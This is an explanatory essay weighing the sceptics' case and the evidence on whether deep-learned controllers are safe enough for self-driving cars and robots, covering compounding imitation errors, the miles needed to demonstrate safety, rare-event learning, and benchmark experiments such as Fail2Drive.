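# Is deep learning safe enough to control robots and self-driving cars? The sceptics' case and the evidence

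## Learned robot controllers and what the sceptics doubted

Deep learning makes software by fitting a neural network, a large adjustable formula, to data or to the results of trial and error. It spread through computer vision after 2012, and roboticists soon used it to decide how machines should move. Cars that depend on it now operate commercially. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered paid rides in about a dozen cities by July 2026, according to Shirouzu's Reuters article *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*. Some roboticists doubted early on that such software should control a machine that can kill someone.

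### Braking for a pedestrian

In a hand-written controller, an engineer decides when a car should brake and writes that down as a rule. For example, the car must brake hard whenever its sensors detect a person in its lane closer than its stopping distance plus a margin. The stopping distance is d = v·t + v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, d is about 21 metres. Anyone can check the arithmetic and work out what the car will do at any speed and distance. The rule does not help with recognising a person in a camera image or judging whether someone on the kerb is about to step out.

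A learned controller, which researchers also call a policy, has no such rule. Its neural network takes the numbers that make up a camera image, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. It repeats this through many layers to produce an output such as a braking force. Training sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values, measuring how bad the output is, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that improves the output, many times over. The finished controller may well brake at 21 metres too, but the stopping distance is not written anywhere in it. An engineer generally has to test the controller to find out how it responds to a wheelchair user at dusk.

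There are two main ways to measure "bad". Imitation learning compares the network's actions with an expert's. Given recorded sensor readings oᵢ and the expert's actions aᵢ, training adjusts the network's weights to make the sum of (π(oᵢ) − aᵢ)² small, where π(oᵢ) is the network's action. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts without an expert to copy, a reward function scores the outcome, and training raises the expected total score. A reward for the pedestrian task might be 1 point for each metre of progress, minus 10 for a harsh stop and minus 10,000 for hitting someone. These figures are invented, but a developer has to choose some, and the choice affects what the controller learns. With these figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a person lowers the expected score by 10 points, exactly as much as one harsh stop.

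Trial and error mostly happens in simulation because it is impractical on a real robot. In *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) described a robot arm trained to reach for a target. Training took about 50 million steps, which a computer cluster finished in 24 hours. They calculated that the real arm would have needed 53 days of continuous movement.

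Developers divide the work of driving in different ways. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, divided it into perception, prediction and planning in an interview with Ross from about 2020, *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars*. Perception detects a person at the kerb, prediction estimates where she will be in two seconds, and planning sets a lower speed. A modular system keeps these parts separate, so engineers can write some by hand and train others. An end-to-end system replaces them with one trained model that turns sensor data into a planned path or a control command.

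Developers also restrict a system to an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which they designed it. A slow shuttle on fixed streets has an easier domain than a taxi that goes anywhere. These limits reduce distribution shift, the difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use, but they cannot remove it. Roads have a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Pratt's example was a badly tied mattress falling off the roof of a car.

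### The 2016 workshop

Attitudes to deep learning were rather sceptical at the 2015 Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Rome. A group of researchers responded by holding a workshop called "Are the Sceptics Right?" at the 2016 conference. By then, Sünderhauf and colleagues recalled, there were "hardly any skeptics left". McCormac, a doctoral student who attended, estimated in *Are the sceptics right?* (2016) that 150 to 200 people were in the room. When the panellist Pieter Abbeel asked at the end of the day who was a sceptic, about 5 to 10 raised their hands.

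That count is weak evidence about roboticists in general, since people who dislike a method seldom spend a day at a workshop on it. The attendees also disagreed about what a sceptic was. Larry Jackel, who had worked on NVIDIA's self-driving system, suggested a test based on an old bet of his about whether anyone in their right mind would still be using neural networks in ten years. Nobody openly took the sceptical side. Many of those who had raised their hands still considered deep learning an important tool. They were troubled by the lack of guaranteed behaviour in particular situations and the closely related lack of a meaningful measure of how uncertain a network's output was.

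The argument became heated over what should count as good enough for a product. Nicholas Roy, who called deep networks "hyperparameterised function approximators" every time he spoke, favoured the approach of aircraft engineers, who build explicit models of the machine and base rigorous assurance on them. All seven panellists disagreed. They argued that nobody can list every scenario in a test plan, so the industry would have to set failure tolerances, such as a number of crashes per million miles. One of them, Walter Scheirer, compared this to the way factories use statistics to test their products. Many in the room added that a street is far more complicated than the environment an aircraft model has to cover, and that human drivers already cause so many avoidable deaths that a less rigidly tested car might still do a great deal of good.

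A model-based guarantee covers every case in the model, but it is only as reliable as the model, and no one has equations for what a pedestrian will do. A failure rate doesn't require such equations, but it is an average over the miles driven. Two fleets could have the same number of crashes per million miles even if one fleet's crashes were spread evenly across road users and the other's were concentrated among people in wheelchairs.

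Scheirer also presented some evidence for the sceptics' case at the workshop. He had tested leading image-recognition networks on blurred and partly covered pictures, and many did terribly on images that a person would find only slightly degraded. Abbeel accepted that this mattered, and predicted that within about five years a reliable switch would show when a network was no longer equipped for its surroundings. Five years later, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021), in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, still listed knowing "when and what we don't know" among the grand challenges for learned driving. They work at Wayve, a London company that builds end-to-end systems, so they had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

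### What the follow-up paper found missing

The workshop's speakers and organisers set out the technical problems in the 2018 paper. The first is that a network's confidence scores are not calibrated. A classifier that labels objects in an image usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These look like probabilities, but when a network labels objects "pedestrian" with a score of 0.9, it may not be right nine times out of ten.

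This matters when a robot combines several sensors. Suppose the camera network gives a shape a 10% chance of being a pedestrian and the radar gives it 80%. If the sensors err independently and the odds were even beforehand, Bayes' rule multiplies the two odds, 1/9 and 4, for a combined chance of about 31%. But suppose the network is overconfident, and shapes it scores at 10% are pedestrians 40% of the time. The correct odds are then 2/3 times 4, which is a chance of about 73%. A car that brakes above 50% would drive on if it used the network's score, but stop if it used the correct figure.

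Unknown objects are a separate difficulty. Most benchmarks assume a closed set, in which every kind of object in the test also appeared in training. Streets are open-set, meaning that new kinds of object can appear. Sünderhauf and colleagues traced much of the problem to the network's last step, which turns features into a decision. A softmax divides a fixed total among the classes it was trained on, so a new kind of object still gets one of the old labels, sometimes with a high score. A simple linear classifier draws one boundary and counts everything on one side as a car, however far it lies from any car in the training data. Sünderhauf and colleagues described some remedies, such as classifiers that reject inputs too far from known examples, and said much more work was needed.

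The third problem was how researchers measured success. An average score on a fixed set of images can be high and still hide the conditions in which a network fails. The paper proposed borrowing a method from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. Researchers would change one thing at a time, such as rotation, size or how much of an object is covered, and plot performance at each step. In face detection, people and networks both scored near the maximum on the usual dataset, but the curves showed that people were clearly better. Networks have improved a great deal since 2018, but the criticism applies to any average, including the average number of miles between crashes.

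### The case for learning

The optimists thought that neither learned controllers nor the model-based alternative really came with guarantees. Dieter Fox, another panellist and a former sceptic, told the workshop that the confidence bounds model-based methods are supposed to provide are very hard to obtain in practice, and that the resulting algorithms are brittle. He gave the example of hand tracking, where the classical method repeatedly matches a model of the hand to the nearest measured points and needs a good first guess of the hand's position. A neural network that detected the hand afresh in each image looked much more robust.

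The 2018 paper argued more generally that a physics-based controller can in principle work anywhere, because physics applies everywhere. But the robot must know quantities such as mass, shape and friction accurately enough, and small errors can make the controller fail. A learned controller tolerates a wide range of starting conditions and noise within its training regime but performs poorly outside it. On this account, the better choice depends on whether bad estimates or unfamiliar situations are the greater danger. The paper recommended using hand-written algorithms for the parts of a problem that people understand and learning for the rest.

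Hawke and colleagues went further, arguing that hand-written structure has held self-driving cars back. They said that sensors, perception and vehicle control were already good enough, and that decision-making was the bottleneck. A modular system reduces the scene to categories chosen in advance, and a pedestrian walking a bicycle may fit none of them. Prediction and planning are also hard to separate, because whether a pedestrian steps out depends partly on whether the car slows down. A rule-based planner grows into an expert system, a type of program known since the 1980s for breaking when circumstances change. Wolfram Burgard, Pratt's colleague at Toyota, had seen the same problem with rules while working on a modular project. He told Ross that rules such as "teenagers are likely to jaywalk" were extremely hard to tune and sometimes contradicted each other.

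Wayve concluded from this that only a driver learned from data can spread to new places without a team of engineers rewriting it for each city. In 2021 the support for this was mostly analogy with language models and game-playing programs, but there is now some direct evidence. According to The Robot Report, Wayve says its system has driven in more than 500 cities without being tuned for each one. That is good evidence that the skill transfers, but much weaker evidence about safety, since a car can cope with a new city on a test drive and still crash too often over millions of miles. When Wayve began carrying Uber passengers in London in September, the rides were supervised (Wayve, 2026).

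### How much of today's driving is learned

At the leading self-driving car companies, most of the driving system is learned. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Engineers train it end to end, using errors in the final path to adjust the weights in every part, and then compress it into a smaller version that runs in the car. Training also includes reinforcement learning in simulation. The model still produces readable intermediate results, such as objects and road layout, which other software can check, so Waymo's system falls between a pure end-to-end design and one built from separate modules.

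As a second safeguard, a separate layer in the car compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so at least part of the check is probably learned as well. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest record.

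Tesla and Wayve rely more fully on end-to-end models. Vijay Badrinarayanan of Wayve told Shirouzu that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody foresaw. This is Fox's argument from ten years earlier, applied to the safeguard. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at Warwick, expected end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop but would not call either approach safer.

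### Three separate claims

The claim that deep learning is not safe enough can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

One doubt is that learned controllers behave unpredictably in rare situations. If so, an engineer could not use a car's good performance on ordinary roads to reliably predict how it would respond to a mattress in the road or a wheelchair user at dusk. Small errors might also build up as the car's own actions carry it into unfamiliar positions. Experiments and crash records can support or weaken this claim because it concerns how controllers behave.

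Another concern is that learned controllers hide trade-offs between people. A car that passes close to a cyclist to stay clear of oncoming traffic moves risk from one person to another. In imitation learning, that choice comes from the drivers who supplied the data, and in reinforcement learning it comes from reward numbers like the invented ones above. Hawke and colleagues called the design of a driving reward "largely unexplored" and left ethics outside the scope of their paper. Hand-written planners also contain such choices, so the question is whether learning makes them harder to find and change.

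The last doubt is that nobody can verify a controller's safety in advance, even if it is safe. Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a van, and Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Shirouzu that it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Roy would want safety shown by analysis and the 2016 panel would want statistics, while safety standards require an argument that can draw on both. In *The Pervasiveness of Deep Learning in Robotics Research* (2019), Jamieson replied that a lack of guarantees so far does not show that guarantees are impossible, and cited work in which neural networks learned to control a system while a mathematical method kept it stable.

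## Theory: how errors grow and how many miles would prove safety

The doubts about rare situations and verification can both be stated mathematically, and several of these arguments are older than deep learning's spread through robotics. They explain how small errors can build up in a learned controller, and why a car must drive so far before we can learn much from its record about the risk of death. Each argument rests on assumptions, some of which describe a worst case that a real car may never meet.

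### How one mistake leads to the next

A controller's actions change what it senses next, whereas a program that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next. If a car trained to imitate careful human drivers drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, its camera shows a view that is rare in its training data. This distribution shift, caused by the controller's own actions, makes it more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

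Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the expected penalty from a controller's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of a drive. Suppose that a drive lasts T steps, that each step adds a penalty of at most 1 point, and that the controller disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert met. Mistakes would add about Tε to the expected penalty if they stayed isolated, but they can add up to T²ε.

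A controller that makes ten decisions a second for one minute has T = 600. If ε = 10⁻⁵, isolated mistakes would add up to 600 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.006 points, or one bad tenth of a second in nearly three hours of driving. With compounding, the limit is 600² × 10⁻⁵ = 3.6 points, which the controller reaches if all its errors fall on the first step and it never recovers. An average error of 10⁻⁵ over 600 steps then means a 0.6% chance of a mistake on the first step, and 0.006 × 600 = 3.6. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, about 300 steps remain after a typical one, and the expected penalty is about 1.8 points. In both cases, about six minutes in 1,000 go badly wrong and the rest go perfectly.

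On recorded driving, this controller would agree with the expert 99.999% of the time, whether or not it could recover from a mistake. Finding out whether it can recover requires a closed-loop test, in which the controller's own actions change what it sees next.

### Training a controller to recover

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert drives first, and a controller learns to copy the recorded driving. Then the controller drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches. The developers add these corrections to the data, train a new controller on everything collected so far, and repeat the process with the new controller driving. After several rounds, the data include many views from too close to the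 kerb, each paired with the steering that returns the car to its lane.

ε now measures errors in the situations that the controller itself reaches, so the extra penalty is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. This limit grows only in proportion to T. If an expert can always undo a mistake for a penalty of 5 points, the limit in the example falls from 3.6 to 0.03.

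DAgger's guarantee depends on an expert who can recover from mistakes. On an icy bend, one wrong action may ruin the rest of the drive, which makes u as large as T and the limit quadratic again. The expert must also be available for many rounds, and some controller of the chosen type must be able to do well on the pooled data. The proof also assumes a strongly convex error measure, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. Deep networks generally don't have one, so DAgger is a sensible method for them but lacks the full guarantee.

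Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. More laps of expert driving did not help an ordinary imitator, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show it how to recover. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the controller trained with DAgger no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further away and so never showed it how to get past one from close up. The controllers were very simple, but a large network trained on the same data would have the same gap.

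Using DAgger on a public road would mean letting a half-trained car make mistakes in traffic. A simulator avoids that, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) showed that, for a broad class of problems, a simulator can reduce the shift without consulting the expert again. The paper also found that the usual benchmarks were too simple to show the harder kinds of compounding error that occur in real robots, so good results on them are weak evidence that developers have solved the problem.

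### When errors grow more slowly, or much faster

Even without corrections, total error need not grow quadratically with the length of the task. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that it grows only linearly if the imitator trains on the logarithmic loss, which penalises a controller more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The proof requires that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one network handles every step, and that the network can represent the expert perfectly. The last assumption fails if, for example, a driver pulls over because she hears a siren and the controller has only cameras. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

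Such results also rely on the controller matching the expert exactly most of the time. That is realistic when the controller chooses among a few buttons, but not when it sets a steering angle, where the network will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a machine that naturally damps disturbances. Their proof uses two machines, each with its own expert, and recordings too sparse to show which machine the controller is running. Each expert's behaviour steadies one machine and destabilises the other, so a controller that copies closely may copy the wrong expert's behaviour. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than every learned controller they tried.

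Simchowitz and colleagues built that system to be hard and assumed the learner does not know the physics. Carmakers know the physics of a car well, though not how a cyclist will react to it. The result for damped machines covers only controllers whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and involve little or no randomness. The result also no longer holds if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the normal path. This is a good mathematical reason to record drivers correcting deliberate wobbles. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also considers this kind of remedy, on the grounds that a better learning procedure alone cannot prevent the exponential growth.

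Action chunking, the other remedy in that title, means choosing several actions at once and carrying them out before using new observations. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), errors can multiply by a factor of 2ᵀ over T steps in the worst case, and by about (k+1)^(T/k) with chunks of k actions. Over 24 steps, the factor is about 17 million without chunks and 729 with chunks of eight. A controller that chooses a new action at every step, but from older observations, gets the same benefit. Both methods make the car act on old information. At ten steps a second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres without reacting to anything new.

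### Counting miles without a death

Even if a developer trained all these weaknesses away, someone would still have to show it. The most direct evidence is a long drive without a failure. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1−F)ⁿ. To have confidence C that the true rate is below F, the tester needs a distance at which a car with rate F would get through by luck with a probability of only 1−C:

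(1−F)ⁿ = 1−C, so n = ln(1−C) / ln(1−F) ≈ −ln(1−C) / F

The last step works because ln(1−F) is almost exactly −F when F is small. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the car needs to drive about three times the average distance between failures.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, applied this to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. If nobody died, that would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

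Other questions take many more miles to answer. A count of x random events typically varies by about √x, so estimating a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. The bottom row of the table gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 20%.

| What the miles would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
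|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test driving them before release. Their arithmetic still holds, but their assumed fleet of a hundred test cars is out of date. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, much of that while carrying the public.

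Fleets of that size can measure crashes and injuries well. Those figures can be used to infer the death rate only if a learned controller has the same mix of minor and deadly crashes as human drivers. A car that rarely has minor crashes could still fail badly in a few unusual situations. Showing the same thing for a single group of road users that accounts for one death in ten takes ten times the miles, or 2.75 billion.

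### Software updates and new cities

The formula treats F as fixed. The inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini put it in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). But developers of learned controllers change both all the time.

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every two months. Each version then collects about 35 million miles, an eighth of what the formula requires. Miles driven on the old version still provide some evidence if the new version is no worse, but engineers have to show that separately. In a hand-written program, they can sometimes show that a change to the parking code does not affect the braking code. Retraining a network can change every weight in it, so they cannot easily show that a change to one behaviour leaves the others unaffected.

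A new city causes a similar problem. If the fleet drove its miles in dry, sunny places, the failure rate in a snowy city could be several times higher, and only miles in snow would show it. The human benchmark also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. A taxi service on city streets should be compared with human drivers on those streets.

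### Software that must almost never fail

Aerospace engineers faced the same problem long before self-driving taxis. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. A typical requirement is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

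They also asked whether fixing bugs during testing would reduce the time needed. In one set of experimental data, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But by then the program would fail so rarely that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

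The safety target for driving is less demanding than the one for flight software. At 25 miles per hour, human driving causes about one death every 3.7 million hours, some 2,700 times the failure rate permitted for the flight software. The operator of a large taxi fleet may therefore eventually be able to measure its death rate, which an aircraft maker cannot do. This helps explain why aircraft engineering, Nicholas Roy's preferred model, relies so heavily on analysis, and why the other panellists in 2016 could reasonably suggest using crash statistics for cars.

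### Fixing surprises one at a time

Developers usually improve a car by driving it, finding a failure and fixing it. Whether this works depends on how many different kinds of failure there are. In slides for a NASA workshop, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In one version there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Each kind would appear about ten times in a billion test miles, and with luck engineers could fix them all.

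In the other version there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each turning up once per 100 billion miles. The same billion miles would produce about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. Fixing them all would remove only 1% of the kinds, and the car would average 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, another name for the long tail.

Real roads probably have both common and very rare kinds of surprise. Suppose half of the car's surprises come from a few common kinds and half from very rare ones. After a billion miles, the engineers have fixed the common half, and the car drives about 2.02 million miles between surprises. A second billion miles of equally diligent work raises that only to about 2.04 million. A company that extrapolated from its early progress would greatly overestimate its later progress.

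These numbers are invented, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. The argument also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, but a learned controller might do better by generalising. If every fix also removed 49 related kinds, the first billion miles in the version with 100,000 kinds would remove about 39% of the surprises, and the distance between surprises would rise to about 1.65 million miles. How many related kinds each fix removes is therefore a central question, and we can't answer it by counting kinds of surprise.

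Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives reasons to expect less. Some rare cases consist of ordinary parts. Someone resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign may be about to cross, while a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole wants the car to stay where it is. Fixes can also fail, and he cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Cases that are common on the street can still be rare in the training data. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

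### Why rare events are hard to learn from

After a failure is found, the network still has to learn from it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argued that rarity itself makes this difficult, whatever the shape of the tail. Each training step adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on a batch of examples. Suppose that one example in a million is critical for safety, a figure Liu and Feng used in a 2022 version of the paper. With 1,000 examples in a batch, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no critical example. The ordinary examples in those batches still change the weights. On average, these changes cancel out in what the network learns about critical situations, but they add noise.

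Liu and Feng compared two estimates of the best direction from the same data, one using every example and the other ignoring the ordinary ones. They proved that the variance, or noise, is at least 1/p times as large in the estimate that uses every example, where p is the share of critical examples. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, training on every example would take at least a million times as much data to be equally precise. Existing methods for unbalanced data cope with ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

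Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues that training does little to remove rare failures, because a failure with probability p adds only about p to the training score. The car may still repeat the failure whenever a similar scene appears. With the reward invented earlier for the pedestrian task, a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone affects the score only a thousandth as much as one harsh stop.

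The theorem's assumptions are pessimistic in two ways. It assumes that a network learns nothing on average about critical examples from ordinary ones, although a network that learns to brake for ordinary pedestrians surely learns something about wheelchair users. It also assumes that ordinary and critical examples have equally large effects on the weights. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true at the start of training, when the weights are random. Once the network drives well on quiet roads, those examples should produce smaller errors and less noise. Liu and Feng note that neither condition has to hold exactly. They list better generalisation as a possible solution, since people learn to drive in under 100 hours.

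More data helps if developers choose it well. Another million uneventful miles adds almost nothing. The 2022 version explains that crashes alone are not enough either, because a network also needs near misses to learn what separates them from crashes. Developers can also produce failures instead of waiting for them. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a library of 16,000 paths for ones that, in recorded scenes, ran within a metre of the expert's path on average but failed a safety evaluation. They found usable examples for 86% of their training samples and trained a driving model to avoid those paths. The model scored 4.1% higher than the best comparable model on a benchmark of difficult scenes, and it did not get worse at routine driving. This is a modest gain on a benchmark, but it shows that developers can use crash-free recordings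 to teach a model about crashes.

Reinforcement learning deals with compounding errors more directly, because the controller practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to. It does not remove the curse of rarity by itself. If a crash happens once in a million practice drives, the controller has only that one crash to learn from, unless its developers make danger more frequent in simulation. Zhang and colleagues also point to the cost of building simulators and the differences between simulated and real streets.

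Robotaxi operators already use remote assistants for situations the cars have not learned to handle, and Koopman argues that the cars depend on them for common sense. But the car must first recognise that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. An assistant may then take tens of seconds to understand the scene. A car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so the assistant can help only if the car has already slowed down or stopped safely by itself.

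## Experiments: learned drivers and robots in unfamiliar conditions

Experiments measure how often a learned controller fails in conditions that a researcher chooses. Most change one thing at a time, as Sünderhauf and colleagues recommended. If a competent driver would cope with the change, a drop in performance reveals something the controller has not learned.

### One stray point in 100,000

Testers often have no reliable answer to check a sensor program's output against. Metamorphic testing instead compares two of the program's outputs. The tester alters the input in a way that should not affect the output, and counts a failure if the output changes.

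In 2019 Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun used this method on Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo used a neural network to find obstacles in lidar scans, which normally contained more than 100,000 points each. Zhou and Sun added ten random points outside the area where the car would drive. In 27 of 1,000 tests, the software then missed an obstacle on the road.

*A Case Against Mission-Critical Applications of Machine Learning*, a letter in Communications of the ACM, describes a follow-up experiment. Adding a single point to a scan caused 24 of the 27 failures, and adding two points caused the other three. Such a point could come from a particle in the air or from ordinary sensor noise. The scans came from Apollo's own training data, so unfamiliar scenes cannot explain the failures. However, a car scans the road many times a second, so a failure on one scan would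 not usually cause a crash.

In a reply printed with the letter, Ted Lewis and Peter Denning wrote that they had seen a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign after someone altered a few pixels. In another reply, David Parnas, a software engineer, wrote that the same danger exists in any program whose developers do not know its precise behaviour, whether or not it uses machine learning.

### Learning the wrong cue

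A controller that copies an expert can learn to act on any cue that accompanies the expert's action, even if the cue did not cause it. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this causal confusion in 2019. In one of their examples, a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It will match recorded driving very well, but on the road it may never start to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

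Felipe Codevilla and colleagues reported a similar problem in simulated driving that year. In recordings of driving, a car stopped at a red light or in a traffic jam is nearly always still stopped a moment later. Their controllers learned to keep a stopped car stopped and had trouble setting off again.

### The same route with one thing changed

Recent driving models still rely on misleading cues. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests them on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other changes it in a way the models have not seen, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The benchmark's rules forbid training on the changed scenes. The table gives the share of routes each model completed successfully, averaged over three runs.

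| Driver | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

On average, the seven learned models succeeded 22.8% less often. To find out why, Gerstenecker and colleagues tested the four strongest, using a score out of 100 that combines success with driving quality. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at one kind of roadworks, but 0 when they removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign. Each of the two had apparently learned to change lanes for one object that usually accompanies roadworks, and drove on towards a visible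 obstruction when that object was missing.

When a wall blocked the road, the scores of all four models fell from about 100 to 0, including that of TransFuser++, whose lidar measures the distance to the wall directly. In most cases the wall was printed with a photograph of a road. When a small group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of runs. SimLingo can describe the scene in words, and it often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

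Scores fell by 7.2% on average when the models only had to slow down or stop for something that looked different, and by 53.6% when they had to do something unfamiliar, such as wait at a completely blocked road. Two of the models usually reacted correctly to animals with long, visible legs, such as deer, but often missed pigs and crocodiles.

SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenes when the signs' surfaces were altered, with snow and stickers causing most of the increase. This is less serious than it looks because SimLingo still recognised the signs. It stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

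### Rule-based planners

The expert in the last row of the table follows hand-written rules and reads the exact position of every object from the simulator. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, also receives exact positions, yet its success rate fell from 85% to 58%, so perception errors cannot explain the drop. But the comparison favours the expert, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations, partly to check that each situation was solvable. PlanT had not been prepared for them.

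Daniel Dauner and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2023 on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city traffic. Their simple planner followed the centre of the lane, tried out a few speeds and sideways shifts in a short internal simulation, and chose the best. It beat the learned planners in closed-loop tests, though they were better at predicting the path the human driver had taken. nuPlan supplied every planner with a ready-made list of surrounding objects, so the test left out perception, where hand-written rules are weakest.

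### Why scores on recorded driving mislead

Dauner's result shows how an open-loop test can favour the worse driver. Such a test compares a planned path with a recording of a human driver. The car never drives the plan, so the test misses compounding errors. It also rewards closeness to the recording, even when the closer plan is less safe. If the human driver waited behind a cyclist, a plan to overtake with plenty of room scores poorly because it ends far from the recorded path, while a plan that stays within half a metre of the recording but clips the cyclist scores well.

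Sural and Rajkumar (2026) point out in *DriveSafer* that on nuScenes, a popular set of recordings, simple networks that received no camera or lidar data came closer to the human path than the best driving models did. Most driving continues what the car was already doing, so a network can predict it from the car's recent motion. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that also checks each plan for collisions and for leaving the road, a similar "blind" network scores only 65.6 out of 100, compared with 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, a leading model that uses cameras and lidar.

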